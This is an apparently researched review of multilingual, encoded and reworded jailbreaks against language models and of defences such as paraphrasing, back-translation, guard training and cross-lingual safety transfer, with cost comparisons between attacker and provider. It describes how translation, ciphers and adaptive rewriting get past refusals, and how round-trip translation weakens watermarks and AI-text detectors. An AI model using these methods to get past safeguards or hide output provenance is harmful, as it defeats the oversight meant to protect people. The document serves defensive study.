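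On one of the two benchmarks, the helper model's rewrites succeeded 46.3% of the time across eight models. The rule-based rewrites succeeded 11.0% of the time across four, barely above the 10.0% for plain requests. On the four models tested with both kinds, the rates were 56% and 11%. Symbols alone had almost no effect on the success rate, and they made Claude 3.7 Sonnet refuse more often. The helper model's rewrites worked because they expressed the request in different terms, as verse also does.

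GPT-5 answered fewer of the requests written in set theory than older OpenAI models did, but it still answered 27.7% of them, compared with 2.5% in plain English. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did no better than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, answering 67.3% of the set theory requests compared with 65.4%.

Changing a request's tone is a milder attack, and its effect is easy to overstate. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) had GPT-4.1 rewrite harmful requests in eleven tones, such as fearful, curious or threatening, and sent them to 16 models. On 200 requests from HarmBench, the average success rate rose from 10% for the original wording to 36% for the rewritten versions. No single tone averaged more than 13.8%, so the 36% appears to count a request as a success if any of its eleven versions worked. Only the curious, fearful and compassionate tones succeeded more often than the original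 wording, and the threatening and scolding tones succeeded less often.

Style can also matter within a language other than English. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) compares harmful requests in colloquial Bengali with the same requests in the style of a Bengali newspaper, and gives examples that a model refused in the colloquial style but answered in the newspaper style. Requests in the newspaper style got fully harmful answers 13.5% of the time, compared with 18.7% for direct English, but another 50% got partly harmful answers. Counting only fully harmful answers would therefore make the newspaper style look safer than direct English.

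The most recent models in any of these tests are three from Anthropic. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) included an attack that rewrites a request once as a persuasive appeal, without feedback from the target. The attack succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. An attack that searches through many rewrites did only slightly better on Fable 5.1, at 8.75%. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judges agreed. These rates are far below those for verse on most 2025 models, but the rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 suggests that resistance to rewording can weaken from one version to the next.

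### Round trips on finished text

Attackers can also rewrite a model's output to hide where it came from, and the content may be harmless. Some providers mark their models' output with a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that readers do not notice but a detector can find.

In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, and then nudges the model towards green words. Ordinary writing contains about half green words. The detector counts the green words, g, in a text of T words and computes how far the count exceeds chance:

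z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4).

Suppose a watermarked text of 200 words has 140 green ones. Then z is 40 / 7.07, or 5.7, which would almost never happen by chance. Someone then translates the text into French and back. The translator chooses words without the key, and each word it replaces also changes the colouring of the next word. If only a quarter of the words keep their bias towards green, the expected green count falls to 110 and z to 1.4, which ordinary writing often reaches. A paraphrase in English lowers z by as much if it replaces as many words.

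Round-trip translation weakens the watermark but does not remove it. In a 1,600-word text with the same weakened bias, the z-score would be 4, enough for fairly confident detection. A round trip therefore protects a short message from detection better than a long report.

Detectors of AI-written text that do not rely on a watermark usually check for wording that is unusually predictable under a language model. Paraphrasing or round-trip translation replaces one system's word choices with another's, which can push a text below the detector's threshold. The effect is less certain than with a watermark, since translation software also tends to produce predictable words.

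In the Zulu translation attack, the last step is to translate the chatbot's answer into English. This also weakens any watermark that could have linked the text to the provider, even if the attacker doesn't intend it.

### Rewriting the request before the model reads it

The simplest defence replaces every incoming request with a paraphrase. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested it in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) against attacks that append gibberish a program has optimised to suppress refusals. ChatGPT paraphrased each request, and the target model received only the paraphrase.

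| Model | Attack, no defence | Attack, with paraphrase | Plain request, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

The paraphraser usually dropped the gibberish, and success rates went back to roughly those of the plain requests. Paraphrasing helped Alpaca very little, because Alpaca answered 95% of harmful requests even without an attack. The small improvement came from ChatGPT, which sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request and passed on its refusal instead.

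Paraphrasing harmless requests lowered the quality of the models' answers. Performance on a standard test fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues think this was partly because ChatGPT occasionally answered a question instead of rewording it, so the target model received an answer and thanked the user for the information.

Attacks in fluent English are a harder test than gibberish, which is fragile. In *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks*, Yung, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2024) used prompts from PAIR, an automated method in which one model repeatedly rewrites a request until another answers it. They used Google Translate to translate each prompt into three non-Indo-European languages in turn, then back into English.

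On Vicuna, the round trip cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 26%, while translating through a single intermediate language cut it only to 52%. The translated prompts were 6% to 7% shorter and contained almost 20% fewer words outside a list of 3,000 common English words. Sorokoletova and colleagues saw the opposite in verse, where less obvious synonyms had replaced the words that trigger refusals.

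Round-trip translation reduced accuracy substantially for a defence that would apply to every request. GPT-4 solved 435 of 500 school mathematics problems (87%) in their original wording and 357 (71%) after the round trip. Yung and colleagues call this a low impact, but customers would probably disagree, since GPT-4 lost nearly a fifth of its correct answers. The researchers left attacks in other languages for future work, so their results do not show how well a translation-based defence works on a request in Zulu.

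Panda and Rai tested a more targeted rewrite, in which GPT-4.1 turned each emotional request into a neutral one with the same meaning before the target model read it. On HarmBench, the attack success rate fell from 63% to 14% on Llama 3.3 70B. The average over the 16 models fell from 36% to 11%, almost exactly the rate for the original wording. This is strong evidence that tone had caused the increase. The test somewhat overstates how well the defence works, because GPT-4.1 had also written the emotional versions and judged the answers.

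On prompts from JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks found in real use, neutral rewriting cut the share that Llama 3.3 70B answered from 60% for the originals to 15%. The original prompts already contained manipulative framing, which the rewriting presumably removed.

### Attackers who expect the rewrite

All these results come from attacks prepared before the defence was applied. An attacker who knows about the paraphraser can look for wording that survives it. This idea predates widespread concern about chatbot jailbreaks. *Lost In Translation* (2023) found that round-trip translation cut the effect of six attacks on language models by 66% on average, and then presented a method for building attacks that withstand it.

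Rewriting a text removes features that depend on its exact wording but keeps its meaning. *AdvBDGen* (2024) illustrates this with backdoors, hidden triggers that someone plants in a model during training. Round-trip translation can remove triggers made of rare words, but triggers based on a sentence's meaning or on a short everyday phrase survived translation into French, Russian and Spanish and back. A jailbreak that works through its argument or fictional setting should survive for the same reason.

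*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports two runs of the PAIR attack on the same models, the first without access to the defence and the second with the defence in place, so that PAIR could adapt. The table gives PAIR's success rates on 50 requests.

| Model | No defence | Paraphrase, PAIR unaware | Paraphrase, PAIR adapts | Back-translation, PAIR unaware | Back-translation, PAIR adapts |
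|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 92% | 20% | 96% | 6% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64% | 22% | 36% | 12% | 24% |
| Llama-2-13B | 36% | 10% | 46% | 2% | 6% |

Once PAIR could adapt, paraphrasing gave Vicuna and Llama 2 no protection, though it still helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. The true rates of harmful answers may all be higher than reported, because an attack counted as successful only if the judge scored the answer 10 on a scale of 1 to 10.

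### Guessing the request from the answer

Back-translation, the defence that held up better, starts from the model's answer, which an attacker controls less directly than the request. It has four steps:

1. The model answers the original request, and the system holds the answer back.
2. A second model reads only the answer and guesses what request could have produced it.
3. The first model responds to the guessed request.
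4. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the user gets the original answer.

If a poem about weeping candles gets the first model to give instructions for cleaning linen, the second model will probably guess that the request was "How do I get wax out of a tablecloth?", and the first model will refuse that request. Despite its name, the method involves no second language.

The defence doesn't change the wording of a harmless request, so the main risk to ordinary users is that a wrong guess leads to a refusal. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by ignoring guesses that would be unlikely to produce the answer, and they report little effect on answer quality. The defence cannot help when the model would also answer the plain request. It also takes extra computation to make the guess and start a second answer.

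Other defences rewrite a request several times and take a vote. SmoothLLM makes randomly altered copies of the request and refuses if the model refuses most of them. SemanticSmooth uses changes that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases, summaries and translations. If each of five copies independently has a 70% chance of being refused, the majority refuses 84% of the time, but if the chance is 40%, that falls to 32%. Voting therefore helps only when most rewrites expose the harm, and each copy requires another run of the model.

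### Replacing the request or checking a copy

A provider that has a plain version of a request can give that version to the model, or it can show the plain version only to a guard and let the model answer the original. The two arrangements fail differently when the converter makes a mistake. Suppose the converter turns the verse about wax into a question about moonlight. If the model receives the question, it writes about moonlight and the attacker gains nothing. If only the guard receives it, the guard approves it and the model explains how to remove wax.

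Replacement thus prevents an attacker from exploiting a difference between the text the guard checks and the text the model receives. However, every mistake in the rewriting also affects honest users. A student who asks for help with grammar may find that the paraphraser has already corrected the errors. A programmer may lose the misplaced bracket that caused the bug, and a lawyer may get advice on a contract clause whose "may" has become "must". Someone who wants a poem translated needs the model to see the original wording.

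Jain and colleagues suggest paraphrasing only the requests that a detector flags, which would leave most users' requests unchanged. Their detector looked for improbable strings of text and easily caught the gibberish attacks. It would be unlikely to flag a fluent question in the past tense, which contains little improbable text.

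## What each new language or encoding costs the attacker and the defender

A provider that rewrites every request pays to rewrite the harmless ones too, while an attacker pays only for attacks. Each new language or encoding therefore seems to favour the attacker, and published prices mostly support this. However, prices don't reflect the quality of the answer, and a cheap translation into Zulu gains the attacker nothing if the instructions that come back are useless.

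### What an attacker pays

Translation costs almost nothing. Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* lists a rate of $20 per million characters, the same as Yong and colleagues reported in 2023, and the first 500,000 characters each month are free. Suppose a request is 200 characters long and the answer 3,000. Translating both costs

3,200 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $0.064,

or about six cents, and the free allowance covers 156 such exchanges a month.

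Attackers can also run a translation model on their own computers, where they pay only for electricity and hardware and no outside company sees the text. Google's *TranslateGemma* is a family of open translation models for 55 languages, and anyone who accepts the licence on the *TranslateGemma model card* can download one. Meta's open model NLLB, which Yong and colleagues mentioned in 2023, covers 200 languages.

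Encoding a request takes even less effort, since most programming languages can produce Base64 with a single command. Attackers can borrow more elaborate encodings from tools that researchers write for testing. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied guards for models that read both text and images, and its code includes eleven ready-made ways to encode a request. UK Government BEIS's *StrongREJECT*, a public jailbreak test, accepts any function that takes a forbidden request and returns an altered one. A tester or an attacker who writes a new converter can therefore try it on a whole set of requests at once.

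Sorting the answers is cheap too. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran and graded a dozen jailbreaks on 313 forbidden requests in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar, or under 0.03 cents per answer. The strongest models cost much more per query than the small one they used for grading.

The risk of losing an account may cost the attacker more than all of this. With invented figures of a 1% ban risk per attempt and $20 for a replacement account, the expected loss is 20 cents per attempt, about three times the cost of translation. The real risk is lower for requests that the provider's monitoring cannot read. But an attacker who succeeds on the tenth language has already sent nine failed requests, and the provider may have recognised several of them.

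### How much a set of languages achieves

An attacker who wants one particular answer can try several forms and needs only one of them to work. The best-of-suite rate measures what such an attacker can achieve:

best-of-suite rate = (1/|B|) Σ_b max_a s_a(b).

Here B is the set of harmful requests and |B| is the number of requests in it. s_a(b) is 1 if attack a gets a harmful answer to request b, and 0 otherwise, so the maximum over all attacks is 1 if at least one attack worked on that request. Suppose researchers test three requests, and Zulu works only on the first and Morse code only on the second. Each attack has a success rate of 33%, but the best-of-suite rate is 67%. In *Blind, Not Weak*, the average rate for a single attack was about a quarter of the best-of-suite rate.

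The 79% that Yong and colleagues reported for GPT-4 is a best-of-suite rate for Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guaraní. If success in each language were independent of success in the others, the four individual rates would leave this share of requests unbroken:

(1 − 0.5308) × (1 − 0.4308) × (1 − 0.2885) × (1 − 0.1596) ≈ 0.160.

If success in each language were independent of success in the others, the attacker would succeed on 84.0% of the 520 requests, compared with the measured 79.04%. The attack would fail in every language for 83 requests, but it actually did so for 109. Some requests are evidently harder to get answered whatever the language, but this lowers the attacker's total by only five percentage points. The same calculation for the other two groups of languages also gives a rate somewhat above the measured one.

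| Group of four languages | Best single language | Any of the four, if independent | Any of the four, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | 53.1% | 84.0% | 79.0% |
| Mid-resource | 13.3% | 29.5% | 21.9% |
| High-resource | 6.5% | 12.9% | 11.0% |

Each additional language raises an attacker's success rate by less than the one before. An attacker who starts with Zulu and stops at the first success would need 1.9 tries per request on average, costing about 12 cents in translation. Guaraní, tried later, adds only three percentage points. By contrast, securing one language helps the provider little while the others remain open. The next table compares the two, again assuming independence.

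| Languages, in order | Requests an attacker can break using only these | Requests still open after the provider secures these |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 66.0% |
| Zulu, Scots Gaelic | 73.3% | 40.2% |
| Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong | 81.0% | 16.0% |
| All four | 84.0% | 0% |

Zulu alone gives the attacker 53 points, but securing Zulu gains the provider only 18, because many of the requests that worked in Zulu also work in another language. A provider that fixes its worst language and reports the improvement in that language will therefore overstate how much safer its chatbot has become.

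### What a provider pays

A provider has to collect examples in each language, have speakers check them, train on them and test the result. Human review costs more than anything on the attacker's side. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 to have five people grade each of 1,361 answers. That is $1.84 per answer, almost 7,000 times the cost of their automated grading.

At that price, human grading of one attack on 313 requests costs about $575 per language, or $11,500 for 20 languages. The provider would have to repeat the work for each new model. The graders in that study read English, so reviewers who know Zulu or Guaraní may cost more and will be harder to find. Automated grading would cost only a few cents per language, but many automated graders give credit to incoherent answers, which are common when a request is in a rare language or a code.

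Showing that a language is safe also takes more tests than showing that it is unsafe. If none of 300 harmful requests succeeds, a tester can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. Testing 20 languages this way takes 6,000 requests, whereas an attacker needs only one success to know that a language works.

A provider that wants a better translator for one language can train a custom one. Google Cloud charges $45 an hour for training, with a maximum of $300 per job. Training also requires thousands of sentences with good translations, and for a low-resource language these are likely to cost far more than the computing. Running the custom translator then costs up to $80 per million characters, four times the standard rate.

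The largest difference is in the cost of each conversation. Suppose each request is 200 characters long and a provider translates all of them at Google's public price, 0.4 cents each. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the provider spends $40 on translation for every attack it checks, while the attacker spends six cents. A large company with its own translation model would pay much less, but it would still pay to translate 10,000 requests to find one attack. A provider could spend less by detecting the language first and translating only requests that are not in English.

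A general-purpose decoder takes more computation than a simple translator. The one in *Blind, Not Weak* uses the protected model to work out what an encoded request means. Compared with a guard alone, it needed 2.2 times as many calls to that model and took 1.9 times as long.

### How false alarms add up

Harmless users bear another part of the cost. If a provider adds a separate check for each language or encoding, every check will occasionally block a harmless request. Let f be the false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless requests that one check blocks by mistake. With N independent checks, the share that at least one of them blocks is

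1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

If each of 20 independent checks wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests, the whole set blocks 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, of them. For the set to block only 1%, each check would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, ten times lower. The usual way to lower the rate is to make each check less sensitive, which lets more attacks through.

A harmless user is denied an answer if any one check wrongly flags the request, just as an attacker who tries four languages needs only one of them to work.

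The 9.5% total is lower if the checks make their mistakes on the same requests, and falls to 0.5% if they all wrongly block exactly the same ones. The provider can also reduce it by sending each request only to the check for its own language, so that a question in Swahili doesn't go through the Morse decoder. This works well for ordinary text in one language, but less well for mixed languages and unfamiliar codes, where the provider doesn't know which check to use and may have to run them all.

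### Paying once or for every format

The provider's costs therefore depend heavily on whether a defence has to grow with each new form of input.

| Defence | What a new form of input costs the provider |
|---|---|
| Refusal training or a guard trained on examples | New examples, review and tests for each language or code |
| A decoder written for one public code | A new decoder for each code, and another check that can raise false alarms |
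| A general translator that produces plain English | Nothing for forms it already handles, apart from tests; new training data for the rest |
| A spending limit or required approval for an agent's actions | Nothing, because the limit does not depend on how the request was worded |

Translating each request can be cheaper than the one-off cost of extending a guard to new languages. Suppose extending the guard costs $20,000 per language and translating a request costs 0.4 cents. The provider could translate five million requests for the price of adding one language, or 100 million for the price of adding 20. A small service would therefore save money by translating, while a very large one might prefer to train the guard, whose running cost hardly changes with the number of languages it covers.

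Attackers can invent a practically endless number of ciphers, so defending against them takes a bounded amount of work only if the defence also works on unfamiliar ones.

General defences still have gaps that the provider must find by testing. Zhang and colleagues used the same decoding instruction for all eleven encodings they tested. It made most of the attacks less successful, but it made requests disguised as computer code more successful. The encodings included a classical language but no ordinary translations, so the results do not show whether the instruction would work on requests in Zulu.

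### Whether the answers are worth having

So far, a success has meant any answer that a judge considered harmful. Souly and colleagues began to doubt that standard when they tried to reproduce an example from Yong and colleagues, in which GPT-4 seemed to give bomb instructions in Scots Gaelic. The original paper printed only the start of the answer. The new answers began similarly but went on to recommend planning, gathering materials, building and testing, with no useful information about explosives.

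This check covered one request, so it does not refute the 43% success rate for Scots Gaelic. It does show that the rate may mean little, because Yong and colleagues counted an answer as a bypass if it engaged with the request and stayed on topic, without grading how useful it was.

StrongREJECT, the test that Souly and colleagues then built, asks for more. Its 313 requests have answers that a person could find online within an hour, so graders can tell a good answer from a bad one. A language model decides whether each answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, on scales that run from 0 to 1. The score is

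score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal scores 0, and an answer that sounds fairly convincing (0.75) but gives few specifics (0.25) scores 0.5. On average, this method scored answers 0.012 higher than the human graders did, while a simple search for refusal phrases scored them 0.484 higher.

The team used StrongREJECT to test 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Most scored poorly, except for PAIR and a set of methods called PAP, in which a second model argues for the request. *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024), a summary by the same team, reports that no other method scored above 0.37 on GPT-4o. It classes translation and Base64 as "empty jailbreaks" that deserve less research. Yet an attacker who tried all 37 and kept the best answer to each request would have averaged 0.95 on GPT-4o, so weak individual attacks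 do not mean the model is safe.

#### Accuracy on harmless questions

The scores are low partly because the attacks make models less capable. In the first version of the paper, Souly and colleagues applied ten jailbreaks to 168 harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-4 answered 78% correctly in plain English, but fewer than half in Hmong or Zulu and 35% in ROT13. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. These figures exclude answers that named no valid option, so the drop in accuracy comes from wrong answers, not just garbled ones.

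Bowen and colleagues report that GPT-4o's accuracy fell even more, from 75% to below 15% with every version of Base64 they tried. That is worse than guessing, which suggests that many of the answers were unreadable.

The team concluded that the jailbreaks that make models most willing to answer also tend to make them least able to. This pattern may come partly from how they measured willingness, which was by searching the answers for refusal phrases. Nonsense contains none, so an attack that only confuses the model scores high on willingness.

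#### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the loss more directly in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Judging whether harmful instructions are correct takes expertise, and researchers rarely have a version of the model without safeguards for comparison. The team therefore made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, using either a standing instruction or further training. They then used eight jailbreaks to get answers and checked them against the known solutions.

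For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the refusals Anthropic had already trained into the model. They replaced the everyday objects in school math problems with bombs or drugs, so that the model declined to solve most of them. To rule out confusion from the odd wording, they kept only problems the model could solve with equally odd but harmless objects, such as unicorns.

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses on the questions it does answer:

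tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 44.5% of the hardest competition problems in the test. Translating the problems into another language cut its accuracy by more than 40%, to below 27%. On the same problems, PAIR cut accuracy by more than 80%, and the largest reduction on any mathematics test was 92%. But filling the prompt with examples of a compliant assistant reduced accuracy only slightly, so a jailbreak does not have to make answers much worse. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the jailbreaks reduced accuracy by at most 26%.

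Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that the jailbreak tax is lower for larger models. For most attacks, it was about the same across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

By contrast, the newer *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy less in more capable models. It tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless biology questions. Claude Opus 4.6, when given the most time to reason, lost very little accuracy under nearly all of the attacks. The two results are compatible, because the Llama models differed in size but belonged to one generation, while the Claude models are newer and the best of them can reason at length before answering.

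The Claude study measured answer quality separately from whether an attack gets past the safeguards, and most of its 28 jailbreaks do not defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. It also assumes that results on harmless biology carry over to harmful requests. Even so, it is the best available guide to recent models, and it advises developers not to rely on degraded answers when arguing that a model is safe.

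### The price of a usable answer

The tax makes it possible to estimate what a usable answer costs. Let c be the cost of one attempt, p the chance that the model answers, t the jailbreak tax and v the cost of checking an answer. If the model would normally get every question right, then

cost per usable answer = (c + pv) / (p(1 − t)).

The attacker pays c for every attempt but checks only the answers that are not refusals. The table uses the 6.4-cent cost of a round-trip translation and the 53.1% success rate for Zulu on GPT-4. It leaves out the price of the query and the risk of a ban.

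| Jailbreak tax | No checking | Checking at $1.84 per answer | Checking at $100 per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.12 | $1.96 | $100 |
| 40% | $0.20 | $3.27 | $167 |
| 92% | $1.51 | $24.51 | $1,252 |

The estimates are rough, partly because the success rate for Zulu already excludes some useless answers. They still show that the loss of accuracy hardly matters if translation is the attacker's only expense, since a usable answer costs about $1.50 even after a 92% loss. The loss matters when checking answers is expensive, because the attacker has to check several wrong answers for each right one.

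How much protection a poor answer gives depends on the task. Someone who asks for a program can test it with little effort, so failed attempts are only a nuisance. Someone who asks how to carry out a laboratory procedure may need an expert, materials and weeks of work to discover a mistake. Small losses in accuracy also add up over long tasks. If each of ten steps is correct 95% of the time, the whole plan is correct about 60% of the time. At 90% per step, that falls to about 35%.

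The gap between the attacker's effort and the provider's is widest when the provider must defend each format separately, the attacker can create formats freely and retry without risk, and the model answers as well in the new format as in English. Invented ciphers come closest to meeting these conditions, and recent models are getting better at using them, which makes the last condition easier to meet. The gap is smaller for natural languages. Their number is limited, and an attacker gains little after the first few weakly defended ones, so a provider could eventually cover every language in which its model answers well.

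The attacker's and defender's costs need not diverge if one defence also covers forms that its developers never saw, since a new cipher then costs the provider nothing extra. They also stay closer if attackers risk losing something valuable when an attempt fails. If access to dangerous topics required a verified identity that cost $2,000 and took some weeks to replace, a 1% risk of losing it would add $20 to the expected cost of each attempt, about 300 times the price of the translation.

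## Training models and guards on more languages and formats

A provider can extend its safeguards by training the model, its guards or both on more languages and codes. How much training this takes depends on whether refusals learned in some languages, such as English and Korean, also work in others, such as Swahili.

### Training on translated refusals

The simplest fix is to translate harmful requests, pair each one with a refusal in the same language and fine-tune the model on the pairs. This works well in the languages used for training, but results vary in others. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this as a baseline on Llama 3.1 8B, with training data in English, Chinese and Korean. On MultiJail, the attack success rate in Korean fell from 37% to 2%. In languages left out of the training, it fell from 39% to 16% in Bengali, but only from 46% to 38% in Swahili. On Qwen2.5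 7B, the rate in Swahili barely fell, from 56% to 51%.

Such training can also damage other abilities. In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on safe answers to harmful requests in several languages. The average attack success rate fell from 16.4% to 5.5%, but the model's accuracy on multilingual school mathematics fell from 56.0% to 44.4%.

### Carrying refusal over from English

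If a model's languages share one refusal mechanism, as Wang and colleagues found, a developer may be able to extend the model's existing refusals to other languages. MPO (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones about as strongly in other languages as it does in English, where this preference is usually strongest. *English as Defense Proxy* (2025) builds its training data from English jailbreak prompts with an added instruction to answer in another language, so that the model's English refusals become examples for that language.

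Other teams that tested MPO got mixed results. Xie and colleagues found that it cut the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B in Bengali from 65.7% to 12.4%. In the LASA study, which trained only on English, Chinese and Korean, MPO cut the rate in Swahili from 46% to 28%. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) applied MPO to the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. The number of unsafe answers to 313 requests fell from 149 to 78 in Japanese but rose from 109 to 135 in Hebrew. A method that helps in most languages therefore may not help in all of them.

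#### LASA

LASA, short for Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment, looks for the place inside the model where meaning matters more than language. It has three stages:

1. The researchers give the model the same requests in several languages. At each layer they compute two silhouette scores, one for how tightly the versions of each request cluster and one for how tightly the requests in each language cluster. They pick the layer where the first score exceeds the second by the most.
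2. They freeze the model and train a small classifier to label requests harmful or harmless from the activations at that layer.
3. They fine-tune the model to take the classifier's verdict into account. When the classifier detects harm, the system adds a short note in English that tells the model to refuse in the user's language.

In symbols, the chosen layer is

L = argmax_l [S_meaning(l) − S_language(l)].

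In Llama 3.1 8B, this is layer 14 of 32, where the English, Korean and Swahili versions of the wax question should have similar internal representations, so a classifier trained on only the English and Korean versions can still label the Swahili one.

The table compares attack success rates on MultiJail in two languages that were not in the training data for any of the methods. KTO is a general method for training a model on answers marked desirable or undesirable.

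| Method, trained on English, Chinese and Korean | Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | Llama 3.1 8B, Bengali | Qwen2.5 7B, Swahili | Qwen2.5 7B, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46% | 39% | 56% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 38% | 16% | 51% | 13% |
| KTO | 19% | 9% | 57% | 11% |
| MPO | 28% | 14% | 46% | 16% |
| LASA | 8% | 5% | 13% | 5% |

LASA's advantage is largest in Swahili, where the measurement is also least reliable. GPT-4o judged the answers, and its verdicts matched human labels 96.5% of the time overall but only 80% in Swahili. That check covered 200 answers in ten languages, or about 20 per language. On a translated version of HarmBench, LASA left higher attack success rates in Swahili, at 16% on Llama and 25% on Qwen. The researchers report that general ability held up, but their tests don't measure over-refusal, which matters because LASA tells the model to refuse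 whenever a small classifier flags a request.

The classifier can only work with meaning that the model has already extracted. In the Qwen2.5 family, its accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's general knowledge score in Swahili and then levelled off. The fitted curve has an R² of 0.988, where 1 is a perfect fit, but a curve with three free parameters would fit a handful of models closely anyway. The pattern is still plausible, and it would mean that the classifier's coverage of a language keeps pace with the model's understanding of it.

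LASA was less effective against requests written partly in emoji when the emoji only hinted at the meaning of the words they replaced. On Llama, it cut the success rate from 29% to 3% when the emoji closely matched the words, but from 33% to 11% when they only hinted at the meaning. An ordinary training method called ORPO reached 4% in the second case.

#### Safety Kernel

Xie and colleagues looked for individual neurons (here, single numbers in the output of certain parts of each layer) that respond to harm in every language. For each neuron they computed

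score = z(Δ / ρ) + z(Δ),

where Δ is the neuron's average value on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones, ρ is the spread within the two groups, and z rescales the results so that parts of the model with larger numbers do not dominate. They kept the 5,000 highest-scoring neurons for each of English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali. The neurons on all six lists form the "safety kernel", which makes up 0.12% of the neurons examined in Qwen3-8B and 0.15% in Llama 3.1 8B.

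Zeroing the kernel neurons raised Qwen's average attack success rate from 16.4% to 69.1%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons raised it only to 17.6%. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on safe answers in several languages, changing only the output of the kernel neurons. In five languages they had not used to find the kernel (Vietnamese, Javanese, German, Japanese and Russian), the average attack success rate fell from 14.4% to 9.0% on Qwen and from 18.7% to 4.8% on Llama.

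This is weaker evidence of transfer than LASA's, because the paper does not establish that the fine-tuning data excluded those five languages. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data also made both models slightly safer than the kernel method did. The kernel method's advantage is that it preserved other abilities. Qwen's score on the mathematics test rose from 56.0% to 58.0% after its use.

### Safety data in English only

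LASA and Safety Kernel used fairly small models, and LASA tested Qwen3 models without having them reason before answering. A model that reasons first may need much less multilingual safety data. The main evidence is OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, which teaches a model the text of the company's safety policies and trains it to reason about them before replying.

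In an ablation (a test that removes part of a method to see what it contributes), the researchers limited the safety data to unencoded English. The resulting model resisted attacks in other languages and in encodings about as well as a model trained on the full data.

The ablation is a counterexample to the view that developers must collect refusals for every language and code, and so will always be behind. A plausible reason is that reasoning gives the model a chance to translate or decode the request itself. If it decodes a Base64 string into a question about candle wax, it can apply the same policy as it would to the question in English.

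However, the researchers restricted only the safety data, and the model's pretraining data still included many languages and codes. The result is therefore evidence of transfer to forms that a model handles well, but it leaves open whether the transfer extends to Guaraní or to a cipher that an attacker invents. Rivasseau's results suggest that transfer is weaker for invented ciphers.

### Guards and their translated data

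Few labelled examples of harm exist outside English and Chinese, so guard developers mostly make them by machine.

| Guard | Languages | Training examples | Machine-made data in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 17 | 1.91 million | About three-quarters of the total |
| Qwen3Guard | 119 supported | 1.19 million | Share not stated |
| MrGuard | 5 in training | 36,000 | About one-sixth of the total |

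*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes 1.47 million of its 1.91 million training pairs, or 77%, as machine translations. The other 430,000 come from real conversations with chatbots. The 1.47 million probably includes the English originals, because it is almost exactly 17 times the size of the starting English collection of about 86,800 examples. Without the originals, the translated share is about 73%.

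The translations seem good enough. Human raters scored them 81 out of 100 on average, and the majority vote on whether a text was harmful was nearly always the same for the original and the translation. Individual raters disagreed with one another far more, so the labels are uncertain in any language.

A bigger concern is that the PolyGuard test set also consists of translations. The researchers report F1, a score up to 100 that falls with both missed harm and false alarms. A version of the guard trained only on translations scored 85.0 on this test set, while one trained only on real conversations scored 64.7. On a group of outside multilingual benchmarks, both versions scored 74.6, although the one trained on real conversations had less than a third as much data. Much of the benefit of translated data therefore appeared only on test questions from the same source. PolyGuard's 17 languages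 are also all widely used. They include Polish, Thai and Hindi, but not Zulu or Yoruba.

Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, nominally supports far more languages, 119 in total. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), 13 languages supply about 94% of its training data, and Chinese and English alone supply nearly half. The team used its own translation model to translate its material into 15 further languages. For most of the 119 languages, the guard must therefore rely on what its base model, Qwen3, learned in pretraining.

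This works surprisingly well. In strict mode, which treats "controversial" text as unsafe, the largest version scored 92.1 in English on a benchmark of toxic prompts and averaged 83.9 over 30 less common languages. In permissive mode, those scores fell to 74.8 and 43.9. The guard evidently labeled many toxic prompts in the less common languages "controversial" rather than unsafe, so a provider that relaxes the setting to reduce false alarms would lose much more protection outside English.

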